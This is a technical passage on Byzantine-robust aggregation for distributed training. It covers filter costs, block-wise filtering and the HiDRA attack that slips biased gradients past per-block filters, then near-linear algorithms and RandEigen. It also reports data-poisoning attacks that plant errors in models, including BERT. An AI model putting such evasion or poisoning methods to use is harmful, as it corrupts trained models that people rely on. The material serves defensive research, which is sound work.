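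Memory grows for the same reason. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, observe that earlier methods keep the whole dataset in memory, which takes space at least quadratic in d. An algorithm could instead reread the data in each pass and store only the filters applied so far. Each filter is a direction and a cut-off, which take about d numbers to store, but there can be up to d filters, so the total can again be quadratic. Their algorithm needs only a few filters, which reduces the memory to d times a power of log d. If it can read the data only once, it needs even more data, about d²/ε vectors. A server with 100 machines avoids this memory problem because it can record the effect of all earlier filters in 100 weights.

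With so few machines, the filter takes little compute, but its error bound grows with the dimension (see the previous section). Sampling error alone is of order √(d/n), or about 3,200 for n = 100 machines, d = 1 billion parameters and σ = 1.

Data and Diggavi suggest using larger samples on each machine, since nobody can add machines in proportion to the number of parameters. If each of the 100 machines averages the gradients of ten million examples, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of about 3,200, and the sampling error falls to about 1. The machines compute a billion gradients in total, each with a billion numbers, so the total work is again at least d². But the machines share this work, which is an ordinary part of training, and the server still receives only 100 vectors and computes their inner products with 10¹³ multiplications.

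### Is the bottleneck fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that no rule with a dimension-free bound can avoid the computation needed to find the top eigenvector, which is the direction of largest variance. They show that any such rule can be used to find this direction, at least for certain inputs, so the rule must be slow if finding the direction is slow.

Their inputs consist of honest vectors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, plus false vectors split equally between two random perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂. The false vectors have lengths close to √d, like those of the honest vectors, so length does not distinguish them. For ε = 0.1, the variance is about 0.05d along the difference b₁ − b₂ and about 0.045d along the sum b₁ + b₂. It is smaller along the sum because both groups shift the overall mean in that direction. The top eigenvector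 therefore lies close to the difference.

The reduction finds this direction with the help of a robust rule:

1. Compute the plain average and the robust rule's output, and subtract the second from the first. The result points roughly along b₁ + b₂, because the false vectors shift the plain average in that direction.
2. Project this difference onto the direction of each received vector. The εn vectors with the largest projections are the false ones.
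3. Take one false vector and find another that is perpendicular to it.
4. Scale both to length 1 and subtract one from the other.

Everything except the robust aggregation takes near-linear time. The theorem therefore implies that, on these inputs, finding the top direction takes at most Õ(nd) longer than robust aggregation.

This yields a lower bound for robust aggregation only if the top direction is hard to find on the same inputs. Choudhary and colleagues say they know of no method faster than O(d³) for such inputs, but they do not prove that the direction is hard to find.

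Power iteration is such a method. On these inputs, the second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.9 times the largest when ε is 0.1, and all the others are far smaller. Each step therefore shrinks the part of u in the wrong direction by about 10% relative to the part in the right direction, and 44 steps shrink it by a factor of 100. Each step takes 2·n·d multiplications, so the whole calculation is near-linear for any fixed ε.

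In an even simpler method, the server picks 100 of the received vectors at random. About 10 of them are false, with about five along each of the directions b₁ and b₂. False vectors along the same direction are exactly parallel, while an honest vector is nearly perpendicular to every other vector in the sample. Comparing all 4,950 pairs therefore usually reveals both directions, and if it doesn't, the server can draw a larger sample. For a fixed ε, the time is proportional to d and does not depend on n.

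The reduction is valid, but it starts from an easy problem, so it cannot rule out a robust rule that runs in near-linear time. Such rules already existed when Choudhary and colleagues published their argument in 2023. Cheng and colleagues presented one in 2018 that is near-linear for a fixed ε, and Dong and colleagues presented one in 2019 that is near-linear for every ε. These results also contradict the statement by Lee and colleagues that all earlier rules with a dimension-free bound take Ω(nd²) time. The quadratic lower bound is false as a claim about the problem itself, except in the sense that the input may already contain d² numbers.

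The belief that the covariance matrix is necessary has nevertheless shaped how people implement spectral filtering. Choudhary and colleagues report that implementers split the vectors into blocks of perhaps 1,000 coordinates and filter each block separately, because a full-size matrix would not fit in memory. With 100 machines, this is slower than computing the inner products of the whole vectors if the program fully decomposes each block's covariance matrix. A billion parameters make a million blocks, and each decomposition takes about 1,000³ operations, so a single pass takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Computing the inner products takes 10¹³, and the server has to do it only once.

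## What is lost when the gradient is filtered in blocks?

Block-wise filtering cuts every vector into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates, runs a separate filter on each block and joins the results into one vector. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues cut each layer of the network separately, so no block mixes coordinates from two layers. The filters run independently, so a machine can lose its weight in one block and keep it in the next.

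Filtering in blocks makes the covariance matrices small enough to fit in memory, but each filter lets a small bias through, and an attacker can introduce such a bias in every block at once.

### Cost and block size

Let q be the number of coordinates in a block. A full eigendecomposition of one block's covariance matrix takes about q³ operations, and there are d/q blocks, so one pass over all of them takes about dq² operations. The filter makes up to 2εn passes, so for a fixed ε the total grows like ndq², as Lee and colleagues report. This is linear in the number of parameters d but quadratic in the block size.

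Lee and colleagues report about 35 seconds per training step for blocks of 1,000 coordinates, 77 for 2,000, 112 for 3,000, 172 for 4,000 and 263 for 5,000. By the formula, blocks five times as large should take 25 times as long to filter, but they took only 7.5 times as long. Fixed overheads probably account for a larger share of the time with small matrices.

The same paper lists about 37 seconds per step for BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, and nearly the same for image networks with about 260,000. The formula predicts a hundredfold difference, even after accounting for the smaller number of machines in the BERT runs. Three of the six block-wise times for BERT match times for the image networks to the hundredth of a second, which suggests a copying error. The BERT times are not evidence of the cost for large models.

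With 100 machines, filtering in blocks does not even save time, since computing the inner products of the whole vectors is faster, as the previous section showed. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the December 2024 version of their paper that approximate methods such as power iteration take only Õ(n²d) time.

### Why the biases add up

Different blocks contain different coordinates, so a bias in one block is perpendicular to a bias in any other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared biases add up:

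total bias² = b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + …

If each of the d/q blocks has the same bias b, the total bias is b · √(d/q).

Take a million parameters in 1,000 blocks, with ε = 0.1 and honest variance 1 in every direction. Suppose also that there are far more machines than parameters, so that measured variances are accurate. As in the earlier example, a shift of 0.3 raises the variance in its direction from 1 to 1.81. This is below the threshold of 2.25, so the filter does nothing. A filter on whole vectors permits one such shift. Block-wise filtering permits one in each block, and together they come to

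0.3 · √1000 ≈ 9.5.

This shift would be obvious in the whole vectors, where the 1,000 small shifts form a single shift of 9.5 along one line through all million coordinates. The combined shift adds (1 − ε)δ²/ε = 0.9 · 90/0.1 = 810 to the variance along that line. Each block contains only a thousandth of the added variance, 0.81, so none of the 1,000 filters detects the shift.

The guarantee weakens by the same factor. With this threshold, the filter keeps the bias below 0.86 when applied to whole vectors, but only below about 27 when applied to 1,000 separate blocks. The coordinate-wise median can have a bias of 140 here, so filtering in blocks keeps part of the advantage over it. Choudhary and colleagues describe the loss as a factor of √d, which is the right scaling for a fixed block size but omits the division by √1000. Halving the worst-case bias requires blocks four times as long and,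 by the formula for computation, 16 times as much computation.

Zhu and colleagues mention the loss in one sentence, saying that filtering in blocks multiplies the amount of data required by the square root of the number of blocks. By the calculation above, the error grows by that factor instead. Since the error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, each machine would need 1,000 times as many examples to make up for using 1,000 blocks.

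### The loss with few machines

The comparison changes when there are fewer machines than parameters. Let λ be the top eigenvalue of the whole honest vectors, and λ₁, λ₂, … those of their blocks. The guarantee is a constant times √λ for whole vectors and the same constant times √(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) for blocks. The sum is at least λ but can be close to it.

The random-matrix formula from the section on training gives both quantities when the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The table shows the results for a million parameters split into 1,000 blocks.

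| Honest machines | Top eigenvalue of whole vectors | Sum of the blocks' top eigenvalues | Factor by which the guarantee weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,201 | 17,325 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 121 | 1,732 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 1,064 | 16 |
| No limit | 1 | 1,000 | 32 |

With 100 machines, cutting the vectors into blocks weakens the guarantee by only about 30%, because the guarantee for whole vectors is already poor. It weakens by the full factor of 32 only when there are many more machines than parameters. Real gradients do not vary equally in all directions, so the guarantee for a particular network could weaken by more or less than the table shows.

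### The HiDRA experiments

In 2023 Choudhary and colleagues tested whether an attack they called HiDRA ("High Dimensional attack on Robust Aggregators") could exploit the bias that every block permits. They trained small convolutional networks to classify images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (320,000 parameters) and CIFAR-10 (1.7 million parameters). Of the 100 machines, 20 were Byzantine, and all machines had the same kind of data. The server ran either the ordinary filter or the no-regret version on blocks of 1,000 coordinates, with the settings that Zhu and colleagues used.

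The attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7% against the ordinary filter, when guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10. The no-regret version of the filter did no better on the first two datasets and was too slow to run on the third. In several settings, the attack reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points.

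The attack also worked with less information and with fewer Byzantine machines. When those machines could see only their own honest gradients, the accuracy losses against the ordinary filter were 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. When only 5% of the machines were Byzantine, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by 74 points. That drop is slightly larger than with 20%, so small differences between runs that end near chance level mean little.

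The server used a threshold λ of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for every block. With ε = 0.2, the bound √(ελ/(1 − ε)) allows a bias of 0.0033 per block, for a total of 0.06 over 320 blocks and 0.14 over 1,700. Choudhary and colleagues derive a formula that gives nearly the same values. The bias they measured matched this formula almost exactly and grew in proportion to √d, and the filters removed none of the false vectors.

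Block-wise filtering did stop an earlier attack designed for the trimmed mean, but very slowly. The filters removed the 20 false vectors one at a time, and Choudhary and colleagues ended that test after 20 rounds because a full run would have taken too long.

Lee and colleagues later ran both attacks against block-wise filtering. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, block-wise filtering kept accuracy on MNIST at 94.1%, compared with 14.7% for plain averaging. Under HiDRA, accuracy was about 10% with either rule. They also fine-tuned BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, with 4 of 20 machines Byzantine. HiDRA reduced accuracy to 43.7% with block-wise filtering and 44.8% with plain averaging, so the filter gave no protection.

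### Would filtering whole vectors have stopped the attack?

Choudhary and colleagues did not filter the whole gradient vectors of these networks, so their experiments neither test that method nor contradict its guarantee. When a filter handles all the coordinates together, the bias HiDRA causes stays within the theoretical limit.

The experiment's settings suggest that a filter on whole vectors would have caught these false vectors. The server assumed that the honest top eigenvalue was at most 10⁻⁵ in each block. If so, the honest variance in any direction across all 320 blocks was at most 0.0032. A bias of 0.06 implies an added variance of about 0.014 in the direction of the combined shift, more than four times that bound. The false vectors would then have held most of the total score, and the filter would have removed more false weight than honest weight. Choudhary and colleagues say that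 HiDRA is not meant to be stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect it.

An attacker who knew that the server filtered whole vectors would choose a smaller shift, though the table above implies that it need not be much smaller for 100 machines and noise equal in all directions. So the study is strong evidence against block-wise filtering with a fixed threshold, but it does not show how well accuracy would hold up if the server filtered whole vectors and the attacker prepared for that. Lee and colleagues later tested filtering on whole vectors (covered in a later section), but they also replaced the fixed threshold, so their test does not isolate the effect of the blocks. The conference's reviewers also pointed out that all three image networks had the same basic design.

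### Possible repairs

Giving each block its own threshold could noticeably reduce the total bias, although the bias would still grow with √d. Choudhary and colleagues argue that separate thresholds would not help, because each must still exceed the honest variance in its block and therefore permits some bias. But if nine tenths of the blocks have a tenth of the variance of the others, separate thresholds reduce the worst-case bias by 56% compared with one threshold set for the noisiest blocks. All the HiDRA experiments used a single threshold.

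Choosing new random blocks each round would not help against a shift spread evenly over all coordinates, because any 1,000 of a million coordinates would contain about a thousandth of the added variance.

A more promising repair is to make one decision about each machine using all the blocks. The server can add up the blocks' matrices of inner products before filtering, which gives the same result as filtering whole vectors. It could instead keep the separate filters and add up each machine's scores over all blocks. In the example with a shift of 0.3 per block, the average score in each block is 8.3 for a false vector and 1.1 for an honest one, but the two groups' scores overlap. Over 1,000 blocks, the totals are about 8,300 and 1,100, with standard deviations of roughly 180 and 50, so they no longer overlap.

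However, totals can hide an attack on a single block. False vectors that lie 10 units out in one block gain only about 80 points there, which is less than two standard deviations of an honest total, so the server would still have to filter each block separately. Neither Choudhary and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested summed scores.

DnC, a rule proposed by Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr, makes a simpler shared decision. It scores vectors on a random sample of coordinates and removes whole vectors. But it makes a single pass, without recomputing the top eigenvector after removing vectors, so false vectors in a perpendicular direction can survive. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,000 coordinates of CIFAR-10 gradients, where they could make the bias as large as they liked. The ordinary filter avoids this weakness by recomputing the eigenvector after each removal.

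Using one block per layer would reduce the number of blocks, so a model with 100 layers would lose at most a factor of 10, however many parameters it had. A large layer's covariance matrix would still not fit in memory, but the server could use inner products instead.

Layer-wise filtering can also limit bias that a filter on whole vectors would miss. Suppose the honest variance is 100 in one layer and 1 in another. A filter on whole vectors may not detect a shift in the second layer until the variance there exceeds 100, so the bias in that layer can be about ten times what the layer's own filter would allow. A server that computes inner products layer by layer can run both kinds of filter with little extra computation. The HiDRA experiments include no test of layer-wise filtering, alone or combined with whole-vector filtering.

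## Which algorithms keep the guarantee in near-linear time?

When there are many machines, an attacker can spread the false vectors over many perpendicular directions, so the number of passes an ordinary filter needs grows with d. Since 2018, researchers have found algorithms whose number of passes or steps grows only as a power of log d. These algorithms work on whole vectors and keep the dimension-free bound that filtering in blocks loses.

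### Guessing the mean

Cheng and colleagues start with a guess ν for the true mean and test it. If the honest vectors have variance 1 in every direction and ν is a distance r from their mean, their average squared distance from ν, measured along the line from ν to the mean, is 1 + r². If the guess is right, this average is 1 in every direction.

False vectors distort this measurement, so the server looks for weights that make the scatter around ν as small as possible. It chooses w₁, …, wₙ to minimize the top eigenvalue of

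w₁(g₁ − ν)(g₁ − ν)ᵀ + … + wₙ(gₙ − ν)(gₙ − ν)ᵀ.

The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the server cannot rely on just a few vectors close to ν. Choosing the weights is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues.

Unless r is very small, the smallest achievable value is close to 1 + r², whatever the false vectors are. Equal weights on the honest vectors give about this value, and other weights cannot go much lower because the cap forces most of the weight onto honest vectors.

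If the value is close to 1, the server accepts the weights and returns the weighted mean of the vectors, which is more accurate than the guess ν. With ε = 0.1 and constants left out, the guess only has to be within √(ε · ln(1/ε)) = 0.48 of the true mean, and the weighted mean is then within ε · √(ln(1/ε)) = 0.15. This is because, as in filtering, false vectors that shifted the weighted mean further would also have raised the top eigenvalue.

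If the value is well above 1, the server uses the program's dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The dual gives a mixture of directions in which the scatter stays large under all permitted weights. The main direction of this mixture lies within about 35 degrees of the line from ν to the true mean. The server moves ν along it by roughly √(value − 1), its estimate of r. This direction is an eigenvector, so its sign is arbitrary, and the server tries both ways and keeps the point with the smaller value. The new guess is at most three quarters as far from the true mean as the old one.

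The first guess is the coordinate-wise median. For 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, it can be off by 14, which gives a value of about 197. Reducing the error from 14 to 0.48 takes at most 12 steps. For a billion parameters, the median can be off by 4,400, and reducing the error to 0.48 takes at most 32 steps.

### The factor of 1/ε⁶

Each step has to solve the program quickly, so Cheng and colleagues invert it. They fix a limit on the scatter and maximize the total weight on the vectors within that limit. Fast solvers exist for problems of this form, and a binary search finds the limit at which the maximum total weight is about 1.

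These solvers give approximate answers, and the running time of the one Cheng and colleagues use grows with the inverse sixth power of the permitted relative error. For data with light tails, the server accepts a value only if it exceeds 1 by at most a multiple of ε · ln(1/ε). If the solver's error were much larger than ε, the server could not tell a good guess from a bad one, so the permitted error must be about ε and the total time is Õ(nd/ε⁶).

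The factor 1/ε⁶ is 10⁶ for ε = 0.1 and 10¹² for ε = 0.01. With 100 machines, a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, nd/ε⁶ is 10¹⁷, or 10,000 times the multiplications needed to compute all inner products. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method is faster than a filter that takes nd² time only if d is larger than 1/ε⁶. Cheng and colleagues mention that a better solver might reduce the factor to 1/ε⁵, which is still 100,000 for ε = 0.1.

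### Quantum entropy scores

Dong and colleagues removed the factor by returning to filtering with quantum entropy scores, which lie between the ordinary filter's scores and scores based on length. The ordinary filter's scores miss false vectors perpendicular to the top eigenvector, while scores based on length miss false vectors that share a direction and have ordinary lengths.

The server chooses a mixture of directions, which it describes by a d-by-d matrix U. The eigenvectors of U are the directions, and its eigenvalues are their shares, which are never negative and add up to 1. U maximizes

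α · tr(UΣ) + S(U), where S(U) = −tr(U log U).

The first term grows when directions with large variance get larger shares. The second, the entropy, is largest when all directions have equal shares. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Physicists use the same entropy for quantum systems, hence the name, but the method runs on ordinary computers.

The solution is

U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ),

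where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is the matrix exponential. U has the same eigenvectors as Σ, and a direction with variance λⱼ gets a share proportional to e^(αλⱼ). The score of vector i is

τᵢ = (gᵢ − μ)ᵀU(gᵢ − μ),

a weighted average of its squared distances from the mean along all the eigenvectors. If α is 0, every direction has a share of 1/d, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows without limit, the top eigenvector takes the whole share, and the score becomes that of the ordinary filter.

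Using several directions is safe because variance far above the honest level must come from false vectors, even if another direction has more variance. The shares add up to 1, so the honest vectors' scatter contributes at most σ² to their average score, as it does along a single direction.

### An example with four directions

Suppose 10,000 machines train a model with 100 parameters, and 1,000 of the machines are Byzantine. The honest vectors have variance 1 in every direction and lengths of about 10. The false vectors have length exactly 10 and lie along four perpendicular directions, in groups of 300, 250, 250 and 200. Half of each group lies on each side of the mean, which keeps the mean at zero.

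If we ignore sampling error, the honest vectors contribute 0.9 to the variance in every direction. The first group adds 0.03 · 10² = 3 in its own direction. The four variances are therefore 3.9, 3.4, 3.4 and 2.9. Dong and colleagues divide Σ by its top eigenvalue before taking the exponential and recommend α = 4. The table shows the scores for different values of α.

| Vectors | α = 0 (length) | α = 4 | α = 40 | No limit (top eigenvector) |
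|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 false | 1 | 14.3 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 250 false, twice | 1 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 200 false | 1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Honest, on average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With α = 4, a cut-off of 4.5 removes all 1,000 false vectors in one pass and almost certainly removes no honest ones. Filtering along the top eigenvector catches only the first group, and filtering by vector length catches none.

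The advantage grows with the number of directions the attacker uses. In the earlier example with a million machines and 10,000 parameters, the attacker used 100 directions, and the ordinary filter needed about 100 passes. With α = 4, all the false vectors score about 28 and the honest ones about 1, so one pass is enough.

### Matrix multiplicative weights

One pass is not always enough. If the variance is 1,000 in one direction and 10 in another, the second direction gets hardly more share than an honest one, and the server can deal with it only after the first. An attacker could also arrange the variances so that each pass exposes new directions. To bound the number of passes, Dong and colleagues choose the mixtures by a rule called **matrix multiplicative weights**:

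U_t is proportional to exp((Σ₀ + Σ₁ + … + Σ_{t−1})/λ₀).

Here Σ_k is the covariance matrix after k rounds of reducing weights, and λ₀ is the top eigenvalue at the start. The exponent sums all the earlier matrices, so a direction's share of the mixture grows for as long as its variance stays large. The no-regret filter described earlier uses a similar rule to update the vectors' weights, but this algorithm uses it to update the mixture of directions and then adjusts the vectors' weights in response.

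In each round, the server computes the average score. If this is above λ₀/3, it reduces the weights of high-scoring vectors until the average is at or below λ₀/3, and in doing so removes more false weight than honest weight. A standard theorem about the rule then bounds the top eigenvalue after T rounds:

λ_T ≤ (2/3 + (log d)/T) · λ₀.

With T = 20 log d, the top eigenvalue falls by more than a quarter. The server then restarts from the new value. An initial step discards extremely distant vectors, which limits the starting variance, so the number of restarts is also logarithmic.

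The theorem gives a running time of Õ(nd) for every ε below some constant. If the top eigenvalue of the honest distribution is at most 1, the distance from the true mean is, with probability at least 0.99, at most of order

√ε + √(d/n),

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. If the tails fall as fast as a normal distribution's and the variance is 1 in every direction, the first term improves to ε · √(log(1/ε)). The server needs only an upper limit on ε, though a loose one weakens the bound.

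### Computing the scores without the matrix

U has d² entries, so the server must avoid forming it. The score can also be written as

τᵢ = ‖exp(αΣ/2)(gᵢ − μ)‖²/tr exp(αΣ).

The series for the exponential turns this into repeated multiplication by Σ, which takes about 2nd operations each time if the server works directly with the vectors. Doing this separately for all n vectors would take time proportional to n²d. Dong and colleagues avoid the extra factor of n by sketching, a form of random projection:

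1. Draw r random vectors s, each with d independent standard normal coordinates.
2. For each s, compute h = exp(αΣ/2)s from the first few terms of the series.
3. For each received vector, average (h · (gᵢ − μ))² over the r vectors h.

This works because, for any fixed vector y, the average of (s · y)² over random s is ‖y‖². The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma on random projection implies that r of order log n is enough to estimate all n scores to within 10%. The average squared length of the vectors h estimates the trace, but the server can ignore the trace if it only needs to rank the vectors.

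The running time is near-linear but has a noticeable constant factor. With r = 200, the typical error in each score is 10%, and one pass with five multiplications by Σ takes about 2,000nd operations. For 100 machines and a billion parameters, that is 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, 20 times as many as computing all the inner products.

A server with few machines needs no sketch. If K is the n-by-n matrix of inner products of the deviations, the entropy scores are exactly the diagonal entries of

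K · exp(αK/n),

up to a common factor. This follows from the identity X · exp(XᵀX) · Xᵀ = XXᵀ · exp(XXᵀ), where X is the table of deviations. A pass then takes about n³ operations, as it does for the ordinary filter.

### What Dong and colleagues tested

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues measured how well the scores separate outliers from inliers, using the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. They did not train any models, and they implemented only parts of the algorithm for estimating a mean.

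Most of the tests used small dimensions: 128 for synthetic data, 100 for word embeddings, and 1,024 for CIFAR-10 images with artificially damaged pixels. On all three kinds of data, entropy scores beat both extremes over a wide range of α. The largest test used the sketched scores on synthetic data in 8,192 dimensions, with outliers in 12 or 15 directions, and the scores again beat both extremes.

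A covariance matrix for 8,192 dimensions takes only 268 megabytes, so this test does not reach sizes where avoiding the matrix is essential. Even the smallest networks in the robust-training literature have about 12 times as many parameters.

The scores did poorly on a dataset of internet advertisements, with a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.72 for vector length and 0.86 for a method based on distances to nearest neighbours. Dong and colleagues explain that the outliers in this dataset stand out individually, so finding them does not require looking for shared directions.

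The scores also work best when the honest data vary equally in all directions. For the words and images, Dong and colleagues first rescaled the data using a separate clean sample. Exact rescaling takes at least quadratic time. Their faster version uses the top 30% of the eigenvectors, which still contain 0.3d² numbers. Gradients usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a training server would need a clean, current sample of gradients to rescale them.

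### Bounds that hold with high confidence

Jules Depersin and Guillaume Lecué independently found another near-linear algorithm in 2019. Dong and colleagues report that it works for distributions with bounded variance and achieves sub-Gaussian confidence intervals, meaning that the error grows as slowly as it would for normally distributed data as the required confidence level rises.

A bound's dependence on the permitted failure probability p matters in training, because the server aggregates thousands of times and a rare failure will eventually happen. One term in Dong and colleagues' bound for bounded variance is √(d/(np)), which is 1,000 times √(d/n) when p is one in a million. In a sub-Gaussian bound, the same p adds only a term of order √(log(1/p)/n), or about √(14/n), which does not depend on d.

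Depersin and Lecué's algorithm relies on the same kind of solver as the 2018 method, and Dong and colleagues call these solvers "not yet practical". The error of their own algorithm also scales better with ε when the tails are light.

Depersin and Lecué's work also contains a way to convert any smaller ε to 1/100 by averaging the vectors in random groups. If ε is 0.001, groups of ten raise the false fraction to at most 1% and divide the variance by ten, so the error stays of order σ√0.001. Combined with the 2018 method, this would replace the factor 1/ε⁶, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, with a constant of 100⁶, or 10¹².

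### A simpler filter using matrix powers

Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the exponential with a power of a matrix, in a filter that generalizes and simplifies one from 2021. The server subtracts roughly the honest variance from the covariance matrix to get a matrix B, and scores each vector by

‖B^(log d) · (gᵢ − μ)‖².

Directions with much less excess variance than the top one become negligible when B is raised to a high power, while those with nearly as much keep some influence. The server sets low scores to zero so that ordinary honest vectors lose no weight, then reduces the weights of the other vectors until the average score is small. It does not need to store the matrices from earlier rounds.

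In the example with four directions, the excess variances are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2. If we take 5 for the logarithm of 100 and scale the scores so that the first group has 100, the next two groups score 16 each and the last scores 1.7, while the average honest score is 1.3. The first pass exposes the first three groups, and the second pass exposes the fourth.

This algorithm also runs in near-linear time and again uses random vectors to avoid forming the matrix. The proof holds for any stable set of honest vectors, even if the attacker inspects all of them before choosing the false ones.

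### Saving memory with a stream

Having few filters also saves memory if the server rereads the data and stores its filters instead of the data vectors. For each filter, it keeps the mean and a few vectors from which it can recompute the scores, so memory stays near-linear in d.

Reading the data only once is harder because the server cannot apply a new filter to vectors it has already discarded. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use each filter as a rule for accepting or rejecting future vectors. To multiply by B repeatedly, the server estimates B from a fresh batch each time. Each estimate's error must be smaller than about 1/√d relative to B, so the method needs about d²/ε vectors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is a billion vectors for 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, compared with about 100,000 for a method that stores them.

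The single-pass version also assumes a weaker attacker than the usual Byzantine threat model does. The attacker may replace the honest distribution with any other within total variation distance ε of it, so the probability of any event changes by at most ε. All vectors are then drawn independently from the new distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that such an attacker can both add false vectors and remove honest ones, whereas in Peter Huber's classical model the attacker can only add them. But the attacker cannot react to the honest vectors actually drawn, which Byzantine machines can usually do. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that their approach withstands an attacker who can react to them if the server reads the data a power of log d times. Whether a single pass can be enough with less than quadratic memory is an open question.

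They also apply the method to distributed training, combining it with the procedure of Yin and colleagues for escaping saddle points. The server repeatedly requests the gradients at the same θ instead of storing them. The analysis assumes that a Byzantine machine's answer is a function of θ, meaning that the machine sends the same false vector each time. A server could enforce this by comparing checksums.

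This saves no memory when there are few machines. With a billion parameters, ε = 0.1 and all unspecified constants set to 1, the algorithm allows about 700 filters, each storing about 30 vectors of length d. That is about 21,000 vectors, far more than the 100 that the machines sent.

### Why are these methods rare in practice?

In 2019 Diakonikolas and Kane called iterative outlier removal, the family that includes the ordinary filter, "the method of choice in practice". The near-linear algorithms have better worst-case running times, but the logarithmic factors and constants can outweigh the improvement. For a billion parameters, Dong and colleagues' algorithm may take up to 20 log d rounds, or about 414, each time it reduces the top eigenvalue by a quarter. If the false vectors have ordinary lengths and share one direction, the variance along it starts at about 10⁸. The outline of their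 proof covers reductions down to a variance of 100, which would take 48 reductions and up to about 20,000 rounds. A real run would probably need far fewer, because the algorithm moves on as soon as it achieves each reduction. With 100 machines and ε = 0.1, however, the ordinary filter never needs more than about 20 rounds.

Researchers working on Byzantine-robust training may also have overlooked these methods, as Lee and colleagues apparently did when they gave the running times of earlier rules.

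A more basic obstacle is that the theorems need a number of vectors proportional to d. Pensia (2024), in *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation*, notes that this makes even the near-linear methods quadratic in d. If only k coordinates of the mean are non-zero, the number of vectors that Pensia's own algorithm needs grows much more slowly with d. Its time grows like d^(1.62 + 3/q), where q is a whole number the user chooses, but the number of vectors grows like (k/ε)^(2q). With q = 10 and ε = 0.1, (k/ε)^(2q) is 10²⁰ even if k is 1.

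Fewer vectors may be enough in practice. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) describes itself as the first large experimental study of robust estimators in high dimensions with relatively little data. On normally distributed data, the best methods nearly matched the lowest achievable error, whatever the dimension or the amount of data. Entropy scoring performed especially well with a new stopping threshold designed for small samples. Other methods did worse when the honest data were not normally distributed, which is a reason for caution with gradients.

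The strongest reason to use an ordinary filter for large models is that near-linear methods mainly save extra passes, and with few machines there are few extra passes and each takes little compute.

Entropy scores could save more computation in a system like Google's phone keyboard. With 6,500 phones, 6.4 million parameters and ε = 0.1, computing the inner products takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. CAF, the filter without a threshold, may then need 1,300 passes of about 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations each, or 3.6 × 10¹⁴ for all the passes. If entropy scores computed from the same inner products cut the number of passes to a handful, the total computation, including the inner products, would fall by a little more than half.

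## Does random projection make filtering work for large networks?

Random projection multiplies every vector by the same random matrix, which reduces the number of coordinates from d to a much smaller number, m. The server can then search the short vectors for suspicious machines and average the original vectors of the machines that remain. Lee and colleagues used this idea in a filter called RandEigen, and in their experiments it kept nearly all the accuracy that block-wise filtering lost under the HiDRA attack. But a projection that preserves the distances between vectors can still lose the direction in which they vary most, so the filter can miss an attack that it would catch in the original vectors.

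### RandEigen step by step

RandEigen needs an upper limit on ε, but no threshold and no clean data.

1. Set m to ln(d)/0.01 and draw a d-by-m matrix A of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m.
2. Multiply each received vector by A to get a short vector.
3. Use power iteration to approximate the top eigenvalue and top eigenvector of the short vectors' covariance matrix.
4. Stop if the top eigenvalue has changed by no more than one part in 100,000 since the last pass, or if at most (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain.
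5. Measure each short vector's distance from the mean along the top eigenvector. Remove the vector with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance. Go back to step 3, for at most 2εn passes.
6. Return the plain average of the original vectors whose short versions remain.

For a million parameters, m is 1,382, and for a billion it is 2,072. The 0.01 is the square of the permitted error, 10%. A projection of this size typically changes the distance between two vectors by only a few per cent. For a million parameters, it shrinks the covariance matrix from 4 terabytes to 8 megabytes.

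### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen on the same tasks as the block-wise filter. They used 100 machines and 100 rounds for the image networks, and 20 machines and 20 rounds for BERT. The table gives the final accuracy. In the columns for HiDRA, a fifth of the machines were Byzantine.

| Task | RandEigen, no attack | RandEigen, HiDRA | Block-wise filter, HiDRA | Plain average, HiDRA |
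|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Film reviews (BERT) | 92.5% | 92.7% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per aggregation on the image tasks, compared with about 37 for the block-wise filter. On MNIST, one attack that plants a specific error succeeded every time against plain averaging, 30% of the time against the ordinary block-wise filter and 10% against RandEigen. In central training, RandEigen cut the success rates of two data-poisoning attacks from 87% and 93% to below 5%. The defence worked for ε up to 0.33. Above that, either accuracy collapsed or the model learned the planted errors.

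In these tests, RandEigen defended against the attacks much better than block-wise filtering did, but the projection may not be the reason, because RandEigen also handles whole vectors and has no fixed threshold. A filter on the exact inner products of the whole vectors would have been the natural comparison. Lee and colleagues say that HiDRA overfits to the block-wise filter's threshold, and they did not design an attack against RandEigen.

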